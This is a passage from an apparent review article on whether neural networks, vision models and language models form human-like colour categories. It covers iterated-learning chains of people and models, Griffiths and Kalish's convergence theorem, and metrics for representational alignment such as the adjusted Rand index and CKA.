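However, coordinates based on human colour perception don't guarantee convex categories. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, gave networks CIELAB coordinates and trained them on about 12,400 colour names that English speakers had used in a game. In the game, a speaker names one of three colours and a listener tries to pick it out. The trained networks then played the game with each other, and the researchers rewarded them for successful communication, whether or not they kept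 to English usage.

Before playing, the networks' vocabularies had an average convexity of 0.60. After playing with a single partner, this fell to 0.24, while the share of successful rounds rose from 87% to 94%. The typical colour of each word was also about 40 CIELAB units from its English counterpart, up from 10 before the game. The partners developed private conventions that worked for them but broke up the categories. With 30 listeners instead of one, such conventions were harder to maintain, and convexity was 0.31. It rose to 0.37 when the researchers also repeated examples of rare colour words during the initial training.

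The English speakers' vocabulary scored only 0.32 on this measure. They used 49 words, many of them rare, whereas the networks used about 14 before the game. Zhang and colleagues think the networks' convexity was probably so high at first because they used so few words. The comparison still shows that a reward can override any preference the networks have for convex categories, even when the input has the human geometry.

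### Networks trained to recognise objects

Networks trained for another purpose offer a different kind of evidence, because nobody teaches them colour names. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) studied a convolutional network that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by people.

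A network like this has no output for colour names, so the researchers borrowed a method from studies of pigeons. They removed the final layer, which names the objects, and left the rest unchanged. They then trained a new final layer to sort images of a coloured word into a few classes. Each class used a narrow band of hues, and together the bands covered only a fifth of the hue circle. After training, they tested the network on hues from the whole circle and recorded where its answers switched from one class to the next.

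The location of one such border proves little, since it may simply lie halfway between two training bands. The researchers therefore repeatedly shifted the bands slightly and trained a new final layer each time. If the network represents hue as a continuum, moving all the bands by ten degrees should move the borders by about ten degrees, but if it already groups hues into categories, the borders should stay where they are. The experiment used 150 band positions for each number of classes from four to nine, for a total of 900 training runs.

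The borders mostly stayed in place when the bands moved. They clustered at about seven points on the hue circle, although some were much sharper than others. The researchers compared pairs of runs and measured how far they had to shift one to line it up with the other. The distribution of these shifts overlapped by 74% with the results of a network trained directly on the seven categories, and by 48% with a simulation in which the borders moved with the bands. It differed significantly from both, so the network does have colour categories, but their borders are not completely fixed.

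Twelve separate computer searches each began with random sets of seven borders, kept the sets whose categories the network learned fastest, combined them, and repeated the process for 40 generations. The searches settled on nearly the same borders as the main experiment, except between green and turquoise, where the main experiment's border was also blurred.

For comparison, ten people, including two of the study's authors, matched colours to one of seven discs on a tablet while the researchers varied the discs' hues. The borders between people's colour categories also tended to stay in place, and they largely agreed with the network's. For both people and the network, the categories were narrow between red and yellow and widest around green.

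A second network with the same architecture also learned from ImageNet, but its task was to distinguish natural scenes from man-made ones. Some of its colour borders were stable, but its categories did not resemble human ones. The architecture and the colours in the photographs therefore can't fully explain the first network's match with human categories. De Vries and colleagues conclude that colour categories can arise as a side effect of learning to recognise objects, without communication about colour.

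This conclusion is reasonable, but people still influenced the network. They chose the photographs and sorted them under human names for objects, and the images recorded colour as amounts of red, green and blue, a format designed for human eyes. De Vries and colleagues report that grouping the colours in ImageNet efficiently might explain some of the borders. They suggest training networks on images from different cultures to see whether the borders shift to match local categories.

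Similar evidence comes from animals. *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement* describes two monkeys with long experience of a set of coloured objects. They had to pick the exact match for a colour from four options, and their errors showed a bias towards four to six categories. Control animals without this experience had only two biases, which the researchers attribute to unevenness in the colour space. The two experienced monkeys were not learning words, though they differed in where their categories lay.

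### How much depends on the task?

Akbarinia, one of de Vries's co-authors, later disputed a special link between colour categories and object recognition. *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (Akbarinia, 2025) compared networks with human names for 209 Munsell chips in eight categories: pink, red, orange, brown, yellow, green, blue and purple.

Each trial used four images of the same shape. Two showed it in the colour under test, and the other two showed it in typical examples of two different colour categories, such as red and orange. A small added classifier, trained beforehand to find the odd one out, picked one of the four. If it picked the red shape, Akbarinia counted this as a vote for orange, because red was apparently further from the colour under test. Testing all 28 pairs of categories, with different shapes and positions, took 162,624 trials per chip.

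The baseline, which used no neural network, assigned each chip to the category whose typical colour was nearest in red, green and blue values. This rule matched the human category for 68% of the chips, so the colour values alone were enough for much of the agreement. A convolutional network trained to recognise objects also scored 68%, and a transformer scored 76%. Judged by these figures alone, learning to recognise objects adds little. But the networks' answers were more confident. When Akbarinia counted only answers with at least 90% confidence, the rule's score dropped to a third while the networks' scores barely changed.

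Akbarinia also tested 24 networks that had the same architecture and were trained on the same images, mostly of indoor scenes, but for different tasks. Their best scores ranged from 16% to 82%, where guessing would give 12.5%. Networks that had learned to recognise objects, classify scenes or divide images into meaningful parts did best. Those that estimated depth or other three-dimensional properties came next. Networks trained to detect edges in a flat image or remove visual noise scored close to chance.

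This comparison limits the objection about human input. All 24 networks received red, green and blue values, but some matched people far less well than the simple rule did. Similar input is therefore not enough to produce human-like categories, because training can weaken the match with people as well as strengthen it. Akbarinia's results also show that object recognition is not the only task that favours such categories. These results are somewhat at odds with de Vries and colleagues' control network, which also classified scenes but did not develop human-like categories. One possible reason is that it only had to tell natural scenes from man-made ones, a much coarser distinction.

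The two methods have different weaknesses. Akbarinia supplied the typical human example of each category, so the networks only had to match each chip to the example it resembled more, without finding the number of categories or their centres. De Vries and colleagues supplied no such examples, but tested only fully saturated hues. Their results also differ, since De Vries and colleagues found the categories in the last layer before the output, while Akbarinia's best matches came from earlier layers.

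### What labels add

Networks that learn from captions match people more closely. Akbarinia tested CLIP, an OpenAI system that learns to pair images with captions. Its visual layers agreed with people on up to 89% of the chips, and the figure rose to 95% when the test used its language component to choose between phrases such as "This is a red shape". Akbarinia attributes the improvement over purely visual networks to language. This is plausible, but CLIP also trained on different images, and far more of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions.

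A more controlled simulation varied only the labels. In *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues (2026) built networks to resemble 12 regions of the human brain. Each network first learned two shades of blue and two of green without labels. The researchers then made two copies of each network. One copy learned a single word for both blues, as in English, and the other learned separate words for light and dark blue, as in Russian. Both learned one word for the two greens.

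The shared label made the network's patterns of activity for the two blues more alike, and the separate labels made them more distinct. The simulation therefore shows one way vocabulary could change how easily people tell colours apart. It doesn't explain why the two blues were similar to begin with, because Tomasello and colleagues gave them overlapping patterns of active units.

### Language models

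A language model trained only on text might learn which colours look alike from how people write about them. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared text-only models' representations of colour words with the positions of those colours in the perceptual colour space CIELAB. They found that the two arrangements correspond, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours given as hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, and the other two models' exceeded 0.6. GPT-4's training on images as well as text was probably not the main reason it did better, because it improved on the older models about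 as much for musical pitch as for colour.

They then gave the models hex codes for the 330 chips of the World Color Survey and asked them to choose from a list of 15 colour names, in English or in Russian. 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers did the same task but saw the colours themselves. The researchers used the adjusted Rand index to measure agreement. The index is higher when two vocabularies group the same pairs of chips together, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

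| Compared with people | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Agreement between two groups of English speakers, one online and one in a laboratory, was 0.73 to 0.75 depending on the task, so GPT-4 matched people clearly less well than the two groups matched each other. Its most obvious error was to call 46 chips turquoise, while the English speakers called 15 chips turquoise.

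In Russian, GPT-4 separated dark blue (*sinij*) from light blue (*goluboj*), as Russian speakers do, but its boundary was different. It called 18 chips mainly dark blue and 33 mainly light blue, whereas people had 29 and 26. The hex codes were the same in both languages, so the differences between GPT-4's English and Russian categories must come from the language of the question and what the model had learned about that language. This is good evidence that text contains a great deal of information about colour categories, but poor evidence that the model has a built-in preference for them. The web has many lists that pair hex codes with colour names, and a model can learn human categories from these lists without preferring those categories to any others.

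Vision-language models accept images, so they can be tested with actual colours instead of the codes. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) asked six fairly small models to name 957 plain colour squares, with 100 answers per colour from each model. All six models used the same 21 terms in about two thirds of their answers. These terms include "green" and "brown" but also "peach", "lavender", "teal" and "magenta".

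The researchers contrast the models' shared vocabulary of 21 terms with Berlin and Kay's eleven basic colour terms, but the models could answer with any everyday colour name, basic or not. People given the same freedom also use far more than eleven names. Zhang and colleagues' English data, for example, contain 49. The 21 terms are therefore not a sign that the models divide colours differently from humans.

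In a more direct comparison, the models gave one-word names to the standard Munsell chips. On 111 chips whose names people largely agree on, the models gave the human answer between 83% and 100% of the time. On all 330 chips, they agreed with two mathematical models of human colour naming only 64% to 83% of the time. Part of this drop is expected, because the full set includes many colours near a boundary. The mathematical models are also imperfect substitutes for people, though Akbarinia reports that they match human names for about 98% and 92% of the chips in his own test.

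The models' vocabularies also differed in ways that perception can't easily explain. GLM4.1V called a wide range of blues "blue", while Qwen2.5 distinguished "light blue" from "dark blue" but was less consistent. GLM4.1V had 24 colour names that it gave to at least one square all 100 times, and Qwen2.5 had only two. When Gomez-Villa and colleagues varied the size of the language component in another family of models but kept the visual component the same, the choice of colour words changed.

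The number of colour terms the models shared also depended on the language of the question: 22 in Chinese, 21 in English, 13 in Spanish, and only six or seven in French, Italian and Portuguese. Speakers of these languages don't lack colour words, so Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the shortage to uneven training data. The counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a term counted only if every model used it, so a single model with poor Italian could shorten the Italian list.

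The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4 and these six models, and may name colours more accurately. But greater accuracy in English would not show which categories a model would favour without a human vocabulary to copy. Invented colour words test this better, and Imel and Zaslavsky used them when they passed vocabularies from one language model to the next.

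## What does passing categories from learner to learner reveal about a prior?

A learner's answers depend on its inductive bias and the examples it has seen. Iterated learning tries to isolate the bias by using a chain of learners. Each learner studies some examples, generalises from them, and produces the examples for the next learner. The influence of the original examples fades as the chain grows, while every learner applies its bias again. Using invented words also prevents learners from just repeating a vocabulary they already know.

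### The convergence theorem

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that along a chain of learners, the probability that a learner speaks a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw. They assumed that all learners share one prior P(h) over the possible languages. Each learner sees data d, computes the posterior P(h | d) by Bayes' rule, and picks a language at random with probability equal to its posterior. The learner then uses that language to produce data for the next learner.

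The proof begins by showing that the prior reproduces itself. Suppose one learner speaks each language h with probability P(h). The probability that this learner produces data d is then P(d) = Σ P(d | h) × P(h), which is also the denominator in Bayes' rule. The next learner adopts a language h′ with probability

Σ P(h′ | d) × P(d) = Σ [P(d | h′) × P(h′) / P(d)] × P(d) = P(h′) × Σ P(d | h′) = P(h′)

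where these sums run over all possible data. P(d) cancels, and the probabilities of everything a speaker of h′ might produce add up to one. The next learner's language therefore follows the prior too, and so does every later learner's.

We still need to show that the chain reaches this state from any starting point. The sequence of languages is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Such a chain, if it has finitely many states, converges to a single distribution when every state can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not cycle with a fixed period. Noise in the data is usually enough to meet these conditions. Without noise, if two languages never produced the same data, whichever one a learner adopted would last forever.

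Griffiths and Kalish point out that this procedure is identical to Gibbs sampling, which statisticians use to sample from distributions too complicated to calculate. Psychologists can therefore hope to sample from a human prior that nobody knows how to write down.

### An example with two languages

Suppose language A has a prior of 0.8 and language B a prior of 0.2. Each learner hears a single datum, which points to the speaker's real language with probability 0.9 and to the other language with probability 0.1. If the datum points to A, the posterior for A is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02) = 0.973. If it points to B, the posterior for A is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.308. Someone who learns from a speaker of A therefore adopts A with probability

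0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308 = 0.906

and someone who learns from a speaker of B adopts A with probability

0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.374.

The probability a that a learner speaks A stops changing when switches in the two directions balance:

a × (1 − 0.906) = (1 − a) × 0.374

This gives a = 0.8, which equals the prior. If the first speaker uses B, the probability of A is 37% for the next learner, 57% for the one after, and 77% by the fifth.

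The outcome changes if learners always pick the most probable language instead of sampling. They then adopt whichever language the datum favors, because a prior of 0.8 can't outweigh a datum that is 90% reliable. Learners switch in each direction 10% of the time, so A's share settles at 50%. Any prior for A between 0.5 and 0.9 would give the same result. If the datum is correct only 70% of the time, a datum that favors B still leaves A with a posterior of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63. Every learner then picks A whatever the datum, and B disappears after one generation.

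| Datum is correct | Sampling: A after 13 learners, starting from B | Sampling: A in the long run | Picking the most probable: A in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 44% | 80% | 50% |
| 90% of the time | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 70% of the time | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The top row shows that a chain can be too short to reveal the prior. With very reliable data, each learner copies the last one so faithfully that the starting language still has a large influence after 13 generations. The last column shows that when learners pick the most probable language, the chain can hide a bias or exaggerate it. If everyone ends up speaking A, for example, the prior for A could be 75% or 99%. Baronchelli and colleagues cite work by Simon Kirby and others in which transmission turns weak biases into strong universals.

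Other departures from the assumptions also change the result. If learners sample, and the datum is correct 90% of the time but they believe it is correct 99% of the time, A settles at 58%. If each learner instead hears one datum from each of two speakers in a large community, and assumes that both speak the same language, A settles at about 92%. A chain therefore measures the prior accurately only if the learners sample, judge the noise correctly and learn from one person at a time.

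Griffiths and Kalish defend the sampling assumption by citing experiments in which people's choices match probabilities instead of always favouring the likeliest option.

### Human chains with colour words

Jing Xu, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths applied the method to colour in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (2013). They ran 30 chains of 13 people, all English speakers, and allowed each chain two to six invented words. Twenty chains started from random labels for the 330 chips of the World Color Survey. The other ten started from regular bands of hue or lightness, to check whether the starting point still mattered later. Each participant saw six labelled chips per word and, with these still on the screen, labelled all 330 chips without feedback. The next participant's examples were a random sample of these labels.

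In the chains that started at random, the scattered labels quickly formed coherent regions, and the vocabularies became more like those in the survey. From the fourth generation on, their average distance from the survey's languages did not differ significantly from the average distance between those languages. This is a fairly loose standard, because the survey's languages vary a great deal. The rotation test is more convincing. When Xu and colleagues shifted the final vocabularies along the hue columns of the grid, the match with the survey became significantly worse. The chains had therefore moved towards the usual colour boundaries as well as towards coherent categories.

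The participants might have been reconstructing English colour categories. To check, Xu and colleagues asked nine other English speakers to sort the chips using six English colour words. The chains' vocabularies remained much further from these groupings than the groupings were from each other. But most chains had fewer than six words, so they would differ from a six-word vocabulary even if every boundary came from English. The researchers accept that a proper control would need speakers of many different languages.

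### Simplicity or informativeness?

The experiment suggests that people share a bias but doesn't show what the bias is. Baronchelli and colleagues suggest that it could be the uneven human threshold for noticing a difference in hue. Others have asked whether learners prefer simple vocabularies or ones that would be useful in conversation.

In 2015, Carstensen and colleagues reanalysed the colour chains and found that the vocabularies had become more informative, so a listener would lose less information about what the speaker meant. A new experiment with words for spatial relations gave a similar result. They concluded that learners themselves favour informative languages, although nobody in these experiments had to communicate.

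In *Simplicity and informativeness in semantic category systems*, Carr, Smith and colleagues (2020) challenged this conclusion by writing both proposals as priors and comparing the chains they produce. Under the simplicity prior, a language's weight is proportional to 2^(−complexity), where complexity is the number of bits needed to describe its categories as sets of rectangles on a grid. Under the informativeness prior, the weight is proportional to 2^(−loss), where loss is the number of bits of information a listener is expected to lose.

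The simulated learners divided an 8-by-8 grid into at most four categories. With the simplicity prior, categories first became connected blocks or stripes, and then some disappeared. The categories became more informative at first, because they were more compact, but less informative as distinctions vanished. The informativeness prior kept all four categories but had no effect on how informative they were until the researchers made it much stronger by raising it to the 500th power. The grid then tended to split into four square quadrants.

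To find out which pattern people follow, Carr and colleagues ran 12 chains with 224 participants. The stimuli were 64 circles in eight sizes, each containing a line at one of eight angles. Participants learned labels for half of the circles and then labelled all of them. Each chain ran for at least ten generations and stopped when two people in a row produced the same vocabulary. Two chains ended with a single word for everything, one with two words, eight with three, and one with all four. Of the ten chains that kept any distinction, eight divided the circles by angle, two by size, and none into quadrants. Over the first ten generations, vocabularies became simpler and easier to pass on, but not more informative.

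These results favour simplicity, and they also suggest how Carstensen and colleagues could have found growing informativeness without a bias towards it. If four categories are scattered at random over the 8-by-8 grid, the average squared distance between two members of the same category is about 21. It falls to about 12 if the categories are four equal stripes, and to about 5 if they are quadrants. Stripes have short descriptions, so a learner who favours only simplicity will already achieve more than half of the reduction that quadrants would, which makes the categories more informative to a listener.

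Imel, Culbertson and colleagues (2025), in *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression*, reanalysed both sets of human chains with the information bottleneck, which measures how informative a vocabulary is for its level of complexity. By this standard, a vocabulary can become simpler and more efficient at the same time. Both sets of chains moved towards the theoretical limit of efficiency. In all but two chains from each experiment, the final vocabulary was more efficient than all 1,000 shuffled versions of itself. Most chains ended between the simplest and the most informative vocabularies possible, which is hard to explain by a preference for simplicity alone.

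However, shuffling breaks up connected categories, so almost any tidy vocabulary would pass this test. The analysis of the circles also depends on how much angle and size count towards similarity. Imel and colleagues tried 11 weightings and chose the one that made the same chains look most efficient, 0.7 for angle and 0.3 for size. These weights stayed fixed, so they can't by themselves produce a trend over the generations, but they do help make stripes of angle look efficient. Imel and colleagues suggest that people may have a flexible bias towards informativeness even when they don't need to communicate, but allow that the result may be an artefact of the experimental design. Two of the four researchers, Jennifer Culbertson and Simon Kirby, had also worked on the study by Carr and colleagues.

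### Adding communication

Real speakers learn a vocabulary and also use it. Carlsson and colleagues simulated both activities with pairs of small neural networks. In each generation, a new speaker network with random starting weights learned from 300 colour names produced by the previous speaker. It then played a game in which it named a colour chip and a listener network guessed which chip it had named. Both networks received a larger reward the closer the guess was to the right chip in CIELAB colour space. Afterwards, the speaker produced the names for the next generation.

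With both learning and communication, the final vocabularies were efficient and about as complex as those in the World Color Survey, even when the networks could use up to 100 words. When the researchers removed the communication game, vocabularies tended to be simpler than human ones, and about 6% collapsed into a single word. When they kept the game but ran only one generation, many vocabularies were more complex than any in the survey.

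This partly reconciles the two views. Learning alone pushed the networks towards simplicity, as Carr and colleagues argued, but the resulting vocabularies were also fairly informative for their complexity, in line with Carstensen and colleagues' results. Communication then kept distinctions that learning alone would have lost. Learning and communication together are a more plausible explanation for human languages than learning alone, since 11 of the 12 human chains with circles lost at least one of their four words, and two lost every distinction.

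Carlsson and colleagues also show why efficiency is weak evidence that a vocabulary is human-like. They built hundreds of artificial vocabularies by choosing typical colours at random and letting each word cover the colours near one of them. These tended to be more efficient than real languages, but 38% of them did not resemble any language in the survey. When the researchers started the full procedure from such vocabularies, the average distance to the nearest real language fell from 0.38 to 0.25 (0 means identical), while efficiency rose slightly. The full procedure must therefore favour human-like vocabularies for some reason besides efficiency.

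The simulation also matched real languages better than the information bottleneck did for three-word vocabularies, where the computed optimum differs from real languages. Most of the simulated three-word vocabularies resembled real ones, and a minority resembled the optimum. The networks had no earlier experience of human colour words, but they did receive some human information. Their inputs were CIELAB coordinates, which are based on human colour perception, and the researchers set how often each colour appeared using estimates, inferred from real vocabularies, of how often people need to refer to it.

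### Language models and English colour words

Before running chains of language models, Imel and Zaslavsky tested how well 39 models could name colours in English. The models came from six families and included Google's Gemini 2.0, Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's much older GPT-2. For each of the 330 chips, a model received three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, and had to choose one of 14 English colour words. Some models also received the chips as images of coloured squares.

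Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion parameters, came close to matching English speakers, but no model matched them perfectly. Many others used a simpler system than English, and some produced no coherent categories. Larger models generally did better, as did those with instruction tuning, which is further training in following requests. But Llama 3.3 did poorly despite having 70 billion parameters and instruction tuning. Two models that failed to match English produced categories similar to those of Mayoruna, one of the languages in the World Color Survey.

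Imel and Zaslavsky also tested saved copies of one model, Olmo 2, from different points in its training. Its agreement with English rose only slightly during the main phase of up to six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of a second phase, which used selected material, including examples of instructions and answers. The jump does not show when the model acquired the categories, because it may have learned colour words earlier and become able to answer the question only in the second phase.

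Seeing the colours did not help the larger models and sometimes made them worse, although it seemed to help smaller ones. The four best models also depended on a familiar numerical code to name colours well. They did much worse with CIELAB coordinates than with amounts of red, green and blue. If the models were grouping colours by how similar they look to people, CIELAB should have made the task easier. Imel and Zaslavsky see the failure as a key difference between how language models and people represent colour. A simpler explanation is that red, green and blue values appear next to colour names all over the web, while CIELAB values rarely do.

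### Invented words in language models

The chains followed Xu and colleagues' experiment closely. Imel and Zaslavsky put the labelled examples directly into the prompt, so the model learned from them without any change to its weights. Each example consisted of three numbers, described only as "features", and an invented word such as "Tovo" or "Zarn". The model then labelled all 330 chips, one at a time, and a random sample of its answers became the examples for the next generation. Chains with two to six words began with the same random examples as the human chains, and the researchers added a condition with 14 words. Chains ran for up to 13 generations, or until two generations in a row used one word for every chip.

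They ran these chains with Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. These models had done well at English naming or, like Llama 3.3, were at least large and instruction-tuned. In all four, vocabularies moved close to the efficiency limit within about four generations and became more like human ones. Gemini's final vocabularies covered about the same range of complexity as those of the human chains and the surveyed languages. The other three models settled on simpler vocabularies, at the bottom of the human range.

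For the simpler vocabularies, being close to the limit means little, because a chain can approach the limit just by losing words. A vocabulary with one word for everything requires no bits and conveys none, which is the best possible accuracy at zero complexity. The rotation test is again more informative. Shifting Gemini's final vocabularies along the hue columns made them significantly less efficient and less like human languages. The results for the other three models were less conclusive.

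Imel and Zaslavsky also tested a simple rule that gives each chip the word of the example with the closest red, green and blue values. In the 14-word condition, Gemini's vocabularies became more efficient and more human-like than the rule's. The other models' vocabularies matched human languages less well than the rule's did. Gemini's result therefore can't come merely from giving nearby colours the same word.

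The other models may have struggled with the length of the task, since the 14-word condition put 84 examples in the prompt. Only Gemini ever repeated about 80% of the labels it had just been given, and only occasionally. Four smaller models did worse, with 19 of their 20 chains ending with one word for everything and the other with two. A chain measures both a model's ability to handle the task and its preferences, so a model that loses track of its examples will appear to strongly prefer simplicity.

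The sampling settings may also have contributed. The three open models ran at a temperature of 0.6, which increases the odds in favour of the more probable word, so that odds of 4 to 1 between two words become about 10 to 1. Another setting keeps only the most probable words needed to reach a combined probability of 90%, and at 10 to 1 the more probable word reaches 90% by itself. If the software applied the settings in this order, as is usual, a word with initial odds of 4 to 1 would be chosen every time. This is closer to picking the most probable answer than to sampling, and the theorem does not cover it.

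The models also labelled each chip separately, with their ten most recent answers in the prompt, rather than choosing a whole vocabulary at once. When the researchers left those answers out, chains collapsed more often. Given these departures and only 13 generations, the final vocabularies are evidence about the models' biases but do not directly reveal their priors. Many chains first became more complex and then slowly simpler, so some may still have been changing when they stopped.

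Imel and Zaslavsky ran a small test with the circles and angled lines, using pictures because Gemini had trouble when size and angle were given as numbers. In four chains with four words, Gemini's categories became compact and depended on both size and angle, whereas people in Carr and colleagues' experiment nearly always ended up using only one of these features. Four chains are too few to establish how Gemini differs from people, but they are a reason to doubt that its human-like colour categories imply human-like biases in general.

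### A model's bias or its training data?

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias towards efficiency and are not merely copying patterns from their training data. The chains do show that the models can organise invented words, which could not have come from any web page. But the theorem can't show where a prior came from. Griffiths and Kalish stress that the prior includes what a learner already knows from elsewhere, and these models were trained on an enormous amount of text about colour.

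Calling the numbers "features" does not remove the model's knowledge of colour. A model that can name colours from three numbers may recognise the same numbers without being told what they are, and then treat "Tovo" as a new word for red. Because the models had done badly with CIELAB, Imel and Zaslavsky ran the chains only with red, green and blue values, the numerical code in which learned colour knowledge could help most. They leave open whether the bias comes from the training data, instruction tuning or the size of the model. The human chains have the same problem to a lesser degree, since every participant already knew English.

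The origin of a model's prior may not matter for predicting how the finished model will generalise, but it does matter for the claim that capable learners develop human categories without learning them from people. Carlsson and colleagues' networks are better evidence on that claim because they started with random weights, although even they were given human colour distances.

Swapping the red and blue numbers for every chip could test whether a model recognises the triples as colours. The swap leaves all the distances between the triples unchanged, so the nearest-example rule would behave the same way. A model that relied only on those distances should also produce equally human-like categories once the researchers swapped the numbers back. If it recognised the triples as colours, it would draw boundaries that suit the swapped colours, and these would fit the real ones less well. Newer models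 have superseded all four that Imel and Zaslavsky used in the main chains, and may be better at keeping track of 84 examples. Their training data also includes more text about colour, so this control would be at least as necessary for them.

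## How is agreement between learned and human categories measured?

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems treat the same things as similar or different. To measure it, researchers compare how the systems group things, how much similarity they assign to each pair, or what they choose in a task. A model can match humans closely on one of these measures and poorly on another, so a claim that it has human-like categories is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

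### Comparing groupings

A partition is a division of items into groups that do not overlap. Sorting the 330 colour chips of the World Color Survey by their most common name gives one. Marjieh and colleagues compared GPT-4's partition of the chips with people's by means of the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs of items. Let a be the number of pairs that share a group in the first partition, b the number in the second, s the number that share a group in both, and N the number of all pairs. If someone filled groups of the same sizes at random, ab/N pairs would share a group in both on average. The index measures how far s exceeds this:

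ARI = (s − ab/N) / ((a + b)/2 − ab/N)

Suppose a person divides six chips into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, while a model divides them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. They disagree only about chip 3. Of the 15 possible pairs, the person groups 6 together, the model groups 7 together, and 4 are together in both. The number expected by chance is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, and the mean of 6 and 7 is 6.5, so the adjusted Rand index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. A single disagreement matters much less in a larger set, and moving one chip between two groups of 165 lowers the index only to 0.99.

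Normalised information distance uses bits instead of pairs. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to state which group of partition X an item belongs to, and the mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) is how much one partition reveals about the other. The distance is

1 − I(X;Y) / max(H(X), H(Y))

which is 0 for identical partitions and 1 for unrelated ones. Take the partitions {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {1, 2, 3}, {4} of four chips. Their entropies are 1 bit and 0.81 bits, and their joint entropy is 1.5 bits. They share 1 + 0.81 − 1.5 = 0.31 bits, so the distance is 0.69. Zaslavsky and colleagues used a version of this distance that also works for words with soft edges.

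The distance makes no allowance for chance, and in this example that is a serious omission. Whichever chip is alone in the second partition, the two partitions share 0.31 bits, so the overlap is no more than their group sizes guarantee. The adjusted Rand index for the same partitions is exactly 0. Adjusted mutual information corrects the problem by subtracting E[I], the average information that random partitions with these group sizes would share. One common form is

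AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I])

and it is also 0 here.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used adjusted mutual information to compare language models with the results of three psychology studies from the 1970s. The studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. The researchers took each model's embedding of each item, which is the list of numbers the model uses to represent the word, and used a standard algorithm called k-means to sort the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. All of the more than 40 models scored above chance, typically about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60 and matched or outperformed models a hundred times its size.

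Partitions don't capture differences in typicality within a category, such as people finding a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues compared people's typicality ratings with how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name. For most models the correlation was below 0.2, and the layers that best recovered the categories matched the ratings less well than the input layer did. The researchers conclude that language models recover the boundaries of human categories but lose finer distinctions within them.

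The evidence for agreement on category boundaries is good, but the evidence about typicality is weaker, because closeness to the word "bird" is only one way a model could represent how typical a bird is. Shani and colleagues analysed embeddings rather than the models' answers, so a model that scored poorly might still pick the robin as a typical bird if asked.

They also conclude that human categories are less efficient than the models' clusters. Their score adds the number of bits in a partition to the spread of the embeddings within each group, and a lower total is better. The clusters come from k-means, which searches for groups with little spread in the model's own space, so human categories, which were not fitted to that space, start with a disadvantage. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that human colour vocabularies are close to optimal, but they measured efficiency in CIELAB, a space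 built around human perception. The two results are compatible if human categories are efficient for human perception and inefficient for the models' embeddings.

### Comparing similarities

A finer comparison uses every pair of items. Researchers make a table for each system, called a dissimilarity matrix, that records how dissimilar the items in each pair are. They then correlate the two tables. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, stress that this works for any two systems, whether the numbers come from brain scans, embeddings or spoken ratings, because the comparison uses only the tables.

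Most studies correlate ranks because different systems' units may not be equivalent. For example, a person and a model might each rank the six possible pairs of four colours from most similar (1) to least similar (6).

| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Red, orange | 1 | 1 |
| Green, blue | 2 | 2 |
| Orange, green | 3 | 6 |
| Red, blue | 4 | 5 |
| Orange, blue | 5 | 4 |
| Red, green | 6 | 3 |

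With n pairs and a difference d between the two ranks of each pair, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 20) / (6 × 35) = 0.43.

Both would divide the colours into {red, orange} and {green, blue}, so their adjusted Rand index is 1. The rank correlation is much lower because they differ on how the two groups relate.

Another method compares only each item's nearest neighbours. It lists the k items most similar to each item in each system, then calculates the share that appear on both lists. In the table, every colour has the same nearest neighbour for the person and the model, so the overlap is 100% for k = 1. For k = 2 it drops to 50%, below the 67% expected from random lists. This measure suits large collections, where the order of very dissimilar pairs may not matter, but the result depends on k.

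Centred kernel alignment compares similarities directly, without turning them into ranks. One first shifts each system's representations so that they average zero, then multiplies them together to get a table of similarities, K for one system and L for the other. The score is

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

where the sums run over all entries. Suppose one system places a dark, a medium and a light grey at −1, 0 and 1, and another places them at −1, −1 and 2, so that it does not distinguish dark from medium. The products of matching entries add up to 9, and the squared entries to 4 and 36. The score is 9 / √(4 × 36) = 0.75. Rotating a representation or enlarging it uniformly has no effect, which is useful because a network's axes are arbitrary. Large networks can get high scores by chance when there are few items, and newer versions correct for this.

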